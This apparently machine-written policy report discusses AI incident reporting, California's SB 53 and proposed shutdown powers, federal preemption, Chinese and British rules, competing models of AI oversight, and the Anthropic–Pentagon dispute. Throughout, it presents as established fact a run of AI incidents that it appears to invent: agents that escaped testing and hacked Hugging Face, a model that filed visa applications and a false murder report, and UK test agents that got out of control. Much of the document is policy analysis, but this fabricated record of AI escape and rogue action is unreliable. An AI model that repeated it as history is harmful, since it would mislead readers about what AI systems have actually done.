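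The Force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that it would not tolerate delay. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* cites Axios's observation that the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement. The government can still pressure developers, which want its contracts and goodwill, but a company that stayed silent would not have broken any rule the Force had made.

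Michael is now designing a process for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and CISA published practices for preparing for incidents during training, which Hoefer describes as voluntary. The next day, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. By 12 November, Michael was reporting progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A standard would define what a report should contain, but requiring developers to file one would need a legal basis.

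### Federal agencies with enforcement powers

The FTC can already take companies to court over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could act against a developer that falsely claimed to test its models in isolation. It can also order companies to hand over documents. It generally can't fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks a settlement or order.

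An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The inquiry could produce evidence that voluntary evaluators have no power to demand. But the FTC's Ferguson is also a vice-chair of the Force, which regards these companies as the main managers of AI risk. This gives the FTC less distance from the administration's policy than an independent regulator would have, though it doesn't show that the inquiry will be lenient.

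The Justice Department has set up its own task force, announced on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend priorities and act as the department's contact with the Force. Its founding memorandum concentrates on protecting American technology from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. It also covers companies that break the law, but creates no new offence.

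CISA helps organisations prevent and recover from cyberattacks, but it doesn't regulate AI developers. It had lost about a third of its staff by the end of 2025, and its duties have since grown. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme in which CISA, the Treasury and the Department of War work with companies to find and patch software flaws faster (White House, 2026). The announcement says the scheme relies on "existing authorities and resources", so it brought no new money or powers.

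CISA also depends on companies telling it about attacks. A 2015 law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, protects companies from some legal claims when they share information about digital threats. CNA reported in November that the law was due to expire in December. Without it, a company's lawyers would have more reason to advise against sharing such information.

### California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which must explain how they protect the weights of unreleased models. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send California summaries of the risks from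 models they use internally.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including a failure to follow its own framework.

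*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends this approach as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule may soon be useless, but waiting to regulate leaves the public exposed, so SB 53 lets developers design their own precautions and gives officials some means of checking them. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but its recommendations don't simply suit developers. It says California needs better evaluation of models and must make sure officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

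Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in at another company, even one as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, doesn't automatically qualify.

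California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI on 16 November over that attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, while telling the public that it tested them under strict controls. Most of this dispute will depend on what OpenAI's staff knew, and a court can order the company to produce its records.

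Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from the practices he objects to (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state is also asking for secure testing, monitoring and $2,500 per violation (Bonk, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). The penalty would be small unless the court counted a great many violations, so an order to change the testing would probably matter more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. Anthropic's and Meta's cases support this claim, though they don't show that OpenAI handled its own warnings properly.

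### Auditors, and a power to shut models down

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the risks of AI models. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Newsom has ordered state agencies to implement both laws faster.

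A panel of four experts advised on further proposed changes, which his administration published in mid-November. Large developers would have to meet state security standards throughout training and use. Licensed auditors would turn those standards into tests. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the auditors would also give the state their findings without redactions. Officials would therefore not face the redactions that are the main weakness of METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic.

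CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state might also assign auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with companies so the companies will keep working with them. Other proposals would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

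The most far-reaching proposal would let officials order a model's immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court after it took effect. Officials would have to choose the mildest measure that removes the danger and lift it when the danger has passed. The proposal has no legal force unless the legislature passes it. Even then, a shutdown order would work only on computers the developer controls, so it would not stop a stolen copy.

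New York and Illinois have followed the model of California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits, which SB 53 doesn't.

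### Attempts to override the states

Developers that operate nationwide would rather follow one set of rules. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that differing state definitions and duties create costs that fall hardest on small businesses. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The argument about small businesses also applies poorly to SB 53, whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue.

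In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Trump administration then tried other ways to limit these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband funding to states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement declaring that federal rules displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

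The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, says that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to override state laws. Its case is strong on the executive order, since an order to federal officials doesn't repeal a state's statute. But pressure on states may work without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's act, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker law before any judge had decided the cases. A new Justice Department task force has since taken over the work of the one created to challenge state laws.

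Congress could clearly override the states by passing a law. The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations. The original text would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to the federal proposal's three-year block on state rules, calling three years "a lifetime in AI".

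In November the bill's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the change, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also expand incident reporting. It would set minimum duties for developers in every state, although courts might have to decide whether a state law is weaker than the federal one.

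Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for binding rules on frontier models. The president is the obstacle, and Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, so they would need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks measures against the theft of model weights, and perhaps mandatory incident reporting, could attract that much support.

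### Britain and China

Britain has no statute aimed at frontier developers, only its voluntary code and voluntary tests. General laws cover part of the problem. Under data protection law, an organisation must protect the personal data it holds and must normally report a leak to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours. The commissioner can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This law may not apply if a thief takes only a model's weights and no personal data.

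China's Interim Measures for generative AI, binding since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public there. Providers must use lawful training data and protect users' information. When a model produces illegal content, they must stop the output, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter. Providers of services that can influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials can order corrections, suspend a service and impose penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

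A Chinese technical standard sets out how providers should test for this. They should sample each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. These figures are much more specific than anything in SB 53 or Article 55. But a fixed set of questions has the weakness that Nasr and colleagues found in fixed tests of defences. Much of the forbidden content is also political, so a model can pass because it refuses to criticise the government, which is little evidence that it would resist a skilled attacker.

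China also has the shortest reporting deadline of the four jurisdictions. Under rules in force since November 2025, network operators have four hours to report a relatively serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have one hour.

No regulator has authority over AI developers in both the United States and China. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two governments would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. If an AI agent from one country attacked a hospital in the other, the channel could help officials quickly establish that nobody had ordered the attack. It gives neither government a right to inspect the other's developers, and neither has promised penalties for failing to report an incident.

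### Stolen weights, and who must hear about it

Suppose a Californian developer has worldwide revenue of $10 billion a year and customers in France and Germany. It has signed the European code of practice and sells a programming agent that customers install on their computers. On Monday 1 February 2027, its staff discover that an intruder has copied the weights of its most capable model.

The table lists the deadlines that could apply. The last column gives the most a regulator could demand for one violation, based on the developer's revenue.

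| Who must hear | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The code treats the copying of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach | 6 February | $300 million |
| National response team and ENISA | The theft endangers the security of the installed agent | Early warning by 2 February, fuller notice by 4 February | $250 million |
| European data-protection authority | The intruder also took personal data that the developer controls | 4 February | $200 million |
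| California Office of Emergency Services | The theft results in death or injury | 15 days after the developer discovers that it has | $1 million |
| State of New York | The theft meets the state's definition of a safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| Investors, through the Securities and Exchange Commission | The developer's shares are publicly traded and the theft is material | Four business days after the company decides it is material | Depends on the case |
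| Super Intelligence Force | It expects to hear about any incident | "Immediately" | None |

If the thief took only the weights and nobody has been hurt, most of the requirements in the table don't apply. The developer has promised to tell the Commission within five days. It may have no legal duty to tell California, where it is based, or the federal government, which is best placed to investigate a foreign intelligence service. It would probably call the FBI anyway, because it would want help, but it could wait until its lawyers were ready.

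Even the duty to tell the Commission about a theft may not bind every developer. The five-day deadline comes from the code, which is voluntary. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a theft may not have caused any of these yet. A developer that hadn't signed the code could therefore argue that it had nothing to report. The Commission would have a better case on security, because Article 55 requires adequate protection for the model whether or not anyone has come to harm. It could demand the developer's records, compare its defences with any commitments it had made under the code, and fine the developer if they fell short.

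California could make a similar case if the developer's published framework described protections that the developer hadn't put in place, at least for weights it had not yet released. The state could seek at most $1 million per violation, or 0.01% of the developer's annual revenue. Because this liability depends on what the framework promises, a developer has a reason to promise little.

If the intruder took only the weights, the customers in France and Germany may hear nothing from the developer, because their right to know depends on their contracts. If the intruder also took records of their requests, the developer would have to tell them without undue delay, and each customer would then have 72 hours to notify its data protection authority if the leak put people at risk. People whom the intruder later harms with the copied model have no contract with the developer, and none of these laws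 requires the developer to warn them individually.

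## Who should have the final say over AI safety

Control over AI safety includes at least four powers: setting the standard a model must meet, inspecting the model and its developer, stopping a release, and making someone pay for harm. Arguments about who should have control often treat these as a single power, but one body can hold some of them without the others. METR can inspect Anthropic's records but can't delay a model. An American court can order a developer to pay compensation, but usually only after the harm has happened. In the United States, developers still hold most of the power to set standards, inspect and stop releases, and their critics disagree about who should have it instead.

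### Leaving it to developers

President Trump's administration wants the AI industry to police itself, according to AFP. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, connects the administration's policy to a fear of falling behind China. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

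Supporters of self-regulation argue that developers know their systems best and can act fastest. Hatheway opposes self-regulation, but her figures support the claim about knowledge. Companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhD graduates go straight to the private sector. Some companies have also built serious internal checks. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) describes a Microsoft team that has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras.

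The 2026 break-ins weaken both claims. OpenAI and Anthropic had better information about their own tests than any outsider, but they didn't use it in time.

There is also the question of who gave developers the right to take risks with other people's safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Politico in October that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026). Societies accept some harm from useful technologies such as cars, but elected governments set the speed limits. Altman's company, by contrast, profits from a risk that falls partly on people who never agreed to it. Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, doubts that companies can be trusted with such choices. In *Slippery slop*, she recalls that Meta began several self-governance projects around 2018,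 and that jury trials later revealed it had hidden evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

Defenders of self-regulation have a better example in nuclear power. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from each company to inspect the others' plants. In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), a member of the institute's advisory board argues that it made the industry safer and improved its economic performance. AI companies could copy the inspections. But nuclear plants also need a federal licence, so a company that ignored its peers would still have to satisfy a regulator. The article concedes that industries usually regulate themselves partly from fear of stricter rules, and that the American government may no longer be able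 to make that threat believable.

### Independent standards and auditors

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks developers have built useful procedures but that no one independent checks whether developers follow them. He doesn't trust a federal regulator to do it. By his account, the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter in June 2026 left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a new cabinet agency for AI, and Senator John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release. Under either plan, the president could fire the person in charge. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Gadinis reads this as a warning about what a federal regulator would become.

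One proposal is to set AI safety rules the way international accounting standards are set. In 1973, professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write those standards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to recognise them unless the committee changed, and in 2001 an independent board took over. Its members worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009, a group of regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not the standards it writes. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards. A similar board for AI would write requirements for frontier developers, and independent auditors would check whether each developer met them.

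This plan depends on the government more than it first appears to. Companies follow accounting standards because the law makes them, and the board became independent only under pressure from the SEC. The SEC is one of the agencies that Gadinis says now answer to the president. Auditors need supervision too. Arthur Andersen approved the energy company Enron's misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors and put the SEC in charge of it. Anthropic's choice of its business partner Accenture as an evaluator raises a similar worry about conflicts of interest.

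Gadinis could rightly reply that an official who can only accept or reject a published standard has less room to reward friends than one who can rewrite it. But his argument against regulators applies mainly to federal ones. The president can't dismiss the European Commission or California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November.

A board would also have to know what rules to write. Accountants had centuries of experience before they agreed on international standards, but AI researchers still can't reliably predict from a test how a model will behave elsewhere. A board could begin with requirements that are easier to check, such as closing off test networks and having somebody watch the logs, which would have prevented or shortened most of the 2026 break-ins.

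### A public regulator

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at an event in Bangkok in October that his children's toys face more regulation than the superintelligence he works on. He compared the industry to a Formula One car driving at night, perhaps without brakes. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, has argued for years that the rules should be binding. In Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety*, he and a co-author warned in 2024 of a "race to the bottom" in which some companies cut corners and everyone else suffers the consequences. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the White House accord lets developers define the scope of their own oversight.

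To see how such a race can start, suppose two developers each expect to earn $10 billion from a new model, and three months of extra testing would cost each of them $1 billion. A developer that tests while its rival doesn't would also lose $3 billion in sales to that rival.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | Developer earns $9bn, rival $9bn | Developer earns $6bn, rival $13bn |
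| Developer skips tests | Developer earns $13bn, rival $6bn | Developer earns $10bn, rival $10bn |

Each developer earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so neither will test if it considers only its own earnings, even if an untested model would do far more than $1 billion of harm to other people. A developer that wants to test anyway gives up $4 billion if its rival skips the tests, but only $1 billion if a rule makes both test. This helps explain why some developers ask for regulation.

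Developers don't always behave this way. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused important work in 2026. But both companies' safety rules allow weaker precautions when a rival is close behind or less careful, which is when voluntary restraint would fail in the example.

Critics of a public regulator doubt that the government has the people to run one. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, wrote in June that he knew nobody in the administration with experience at a frontier developer. He recounts in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, hired a director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that senior officials fired him within days. In *Former FCC Chair Tom Wheeler on AI Regulation* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2024), Wheeler also says that existing agencies lack the right staff, structure and culture, but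 he concludes that the country needs a new, more agile agency.

Britain's experience suggests that governments lack experts partly by choice. The UK AI Security Institute hired experts who found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 in six hours. A government that can recruit experts like these can judge a model. But public ownership doesn't guarantee careful work, since the institute's own AI agents also got out of control during a test.

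Regulators are often slow. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik points out that doctors identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, in the mid-19th century, but federal officials didn't regulate the coal dust that causes it until 1969. Hiltzik still wants regulation. He worries more that AI companies support only rules they designed themselves, a reasonable suspicion about Clark's employer as well as OpenAI.

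Khan argues that officials needn't wait for a new agency to hold AI companies liable. Laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices already apply to them, and several judges have let such cases proceed past the first stage. Lawsuits can change how a company behaves, and California hopes to change OpenAI's behavior this way. Lawsuits would do less to prevent a catastrophe, because no company could pay for damage larger than its value. Khan therefore also wants Congress to consider mandatory tests of advanced systems and independent supervision.

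### A larger part for security agencies

The main argument for involving security agencies is that developers can't yet stop the most capable states from obtaining their model weights, as Anthropic admits. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, therefore wants the government to share what it knows with developers.

The Trump administration has gone much further than sharing information. Its June order on reviewing frontier models before release uses a classified threshold to decide which models it covers. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it couldn't easily comply otherwise. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security institute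 RUSI, attributes Lutnick's order partly to a disagreement over a possible jailbreak.

No other official action in 2026 stopped a released model so quickly, which shows that the government can act fast. But developers had no published standard to meet. Ball argued that even the administration didn't know what would satisfy it, so it would refuse every request for a general release until somebody wrote a standard.

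RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security officials, but objects that a small group now decides who may use these models, using criteria that nobody outside the group can see. The European Commission can also demand access to a model, but its powers to do so are published in the AI Act. RUSI adds that without shared standards, each developer must negotiate with the government alone, and that a company officials have just punished is in a poor position to refuse them.

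Rosen's argument holds up better against these objections than Lutnick's order does. An intelligence service can help guard a data centre without deciding who may use the model inside it. The government's skill at stopping spies is a good reason to give it a role in protecting model weights, but it is little evidence that officials can judge a jailbreak.

### Agreement between states

Even a good national regulator controls only the developers within its reach. In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) want Congress to act but call for rules that are "international in scope". Anthropic has suggested that countries coordinate to slow the whole industry, including Chinese competitors. Without coordination, countries are in the same position as the two developers in the table. A country that requires three months of testing may lose business and military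 advantage to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to wait for the other.

In a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin agrees that no single jurisdiction can limit what AI can do, but thinks the difficulty of verification and self-interest severely restrict what any agreement can achieve. Verification is hard because a forbidden training run uses the same chips as a permitted one, and a copy of the weights fits on a few disks. A country that suspects others of cheating also has a reason to cheat first.

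Supporters can answer that an agreement needn't cover everything. The largest training runs need data centres that use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, though distillation lets a rival achieve more with less computing power. Governments could also start with promises that help both sides even if they don't trust each other, such as warning each other about escaped agents. The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September is one such step. China already has binding rules for public AI services, and Clark said in Bangkok that it wasn't against regulation. But AFP reported in October that the wider coordination Anthropic wants had not happened.

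### How each position divides the four powers

Few people in this debate say who should hold all four powers, so some entries in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | Sets the standard | Inspects | Stops a release | Makes someone pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers decide (Trump administration) | Each developer | The developer and an auditor it chooses | The developer | Courts, under existing law |
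| Independent board (Gadinis) | A board free of both industry and the White House | Independent auditors | Unclear | Unclear |
| Public regulator (Wheeler, Clark, Khan) | The regulator, under a statute | The regulator | The regulator | The regulator and courts |
| Security agencies (Lutnick's order) | Officials, partly in secret | Security agencies | The Commerce Department | Unclear |
| Agreement between states (Beier and MacCarthy) | Governments together | National or joint inspectors | Each government at home | Each government at home |

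A country could combine these positions. Under California's proposals, the state would set security standards, licensed auditors would carry out inspections, officials would order a shutdown in an emergency, and courts would continue to hear claims for damage. This combination uses developers' knowledge without giving them the final say.

The power to stop a release probably needs the most protection against misuse. Critics can attack a bad standard because it is public, but stopping a release harms a company at once by cutting it off from its customers, so an official may get what they want merely by threatening to do it.

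### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government used its power over Anthropic to try to remove two of the company's AI safeguards. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Their contracts allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

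Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without human control, and that surveillance law predated what AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded with an argument about legitimacy, telling the company that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. DW reported that the department also denied any interest in using AI for mass surveillance.

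On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

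Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, the judge ruled in August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, most of which it had stopped defending. The Pentagon had also kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after calling the company a risk, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

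The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. reached a different result on 25 September, voting two to one to let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The law in this case covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges said that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

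The different wording of the two laws explains much but not all of the disagreement. The California judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court found that the government had acted because of a contract dispute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the majority's reading could also cover ordinary features such as software updates. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that the government could now call any contractor a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

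On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

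The Pentagon was entitled to buy from someone else. Amodei called this its "prerogative" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, and the California judge agreed. But punishing Anthropic's unrelated business went well beyond that. Hegseth had a point about legitimacy, since voters didn't choose Anthropic to set limits on the army. But Congress hadn't approved the uses that Anthropic refused either, and it could settle the matter by passing a law on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

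The dispute is good evidence for Gadinis's fear of political control, but it doesn't show that public control of AI is a mistake, since courts reviewed what the government had done and one of them stopped part of it. It also suggests that any official power to stop a model should require published criteria, written reasons, and a quick hearing before a judge. The California judge held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government acted, while the appeals court thought a later review was enough. California's proposed shutdown power would also let the developer challenge a shutdown only afterwards, which is easier to justify if a catastrophe is imminent.

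### What voters and Congress might support

Most Americans seem to want some AI regulation. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Answers to such questions can depend a lot on their wording, and support for rules doesn't establish who should write or enforce them. Voters also don't seem to have settled on a plan. City Journal cites an Ipsos poll in which most Democrats and most Republicans didn't know which party had the better plan.

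These opinions matter mainly because they affect what the new Congress can pass. An AI bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Wiblin thinks that is achievable, but Trump could still veto the bill. Wiblin therefore expects more from narrower measures. Congress could help the government inspect models by putting money for CAISI into a spending or defence bill that the president would find hard to reject. There may also be enough support in both parties for protecting whistleblowers, and perhaps for emergency shutdown powers.

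Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. Committees could require staff from OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions under oath about the break-ins, the models they are training and any safety tests they haven't published. That would give Congress some power to inspect developers, even if it couldn't pass a law to set a standard or stop a release.
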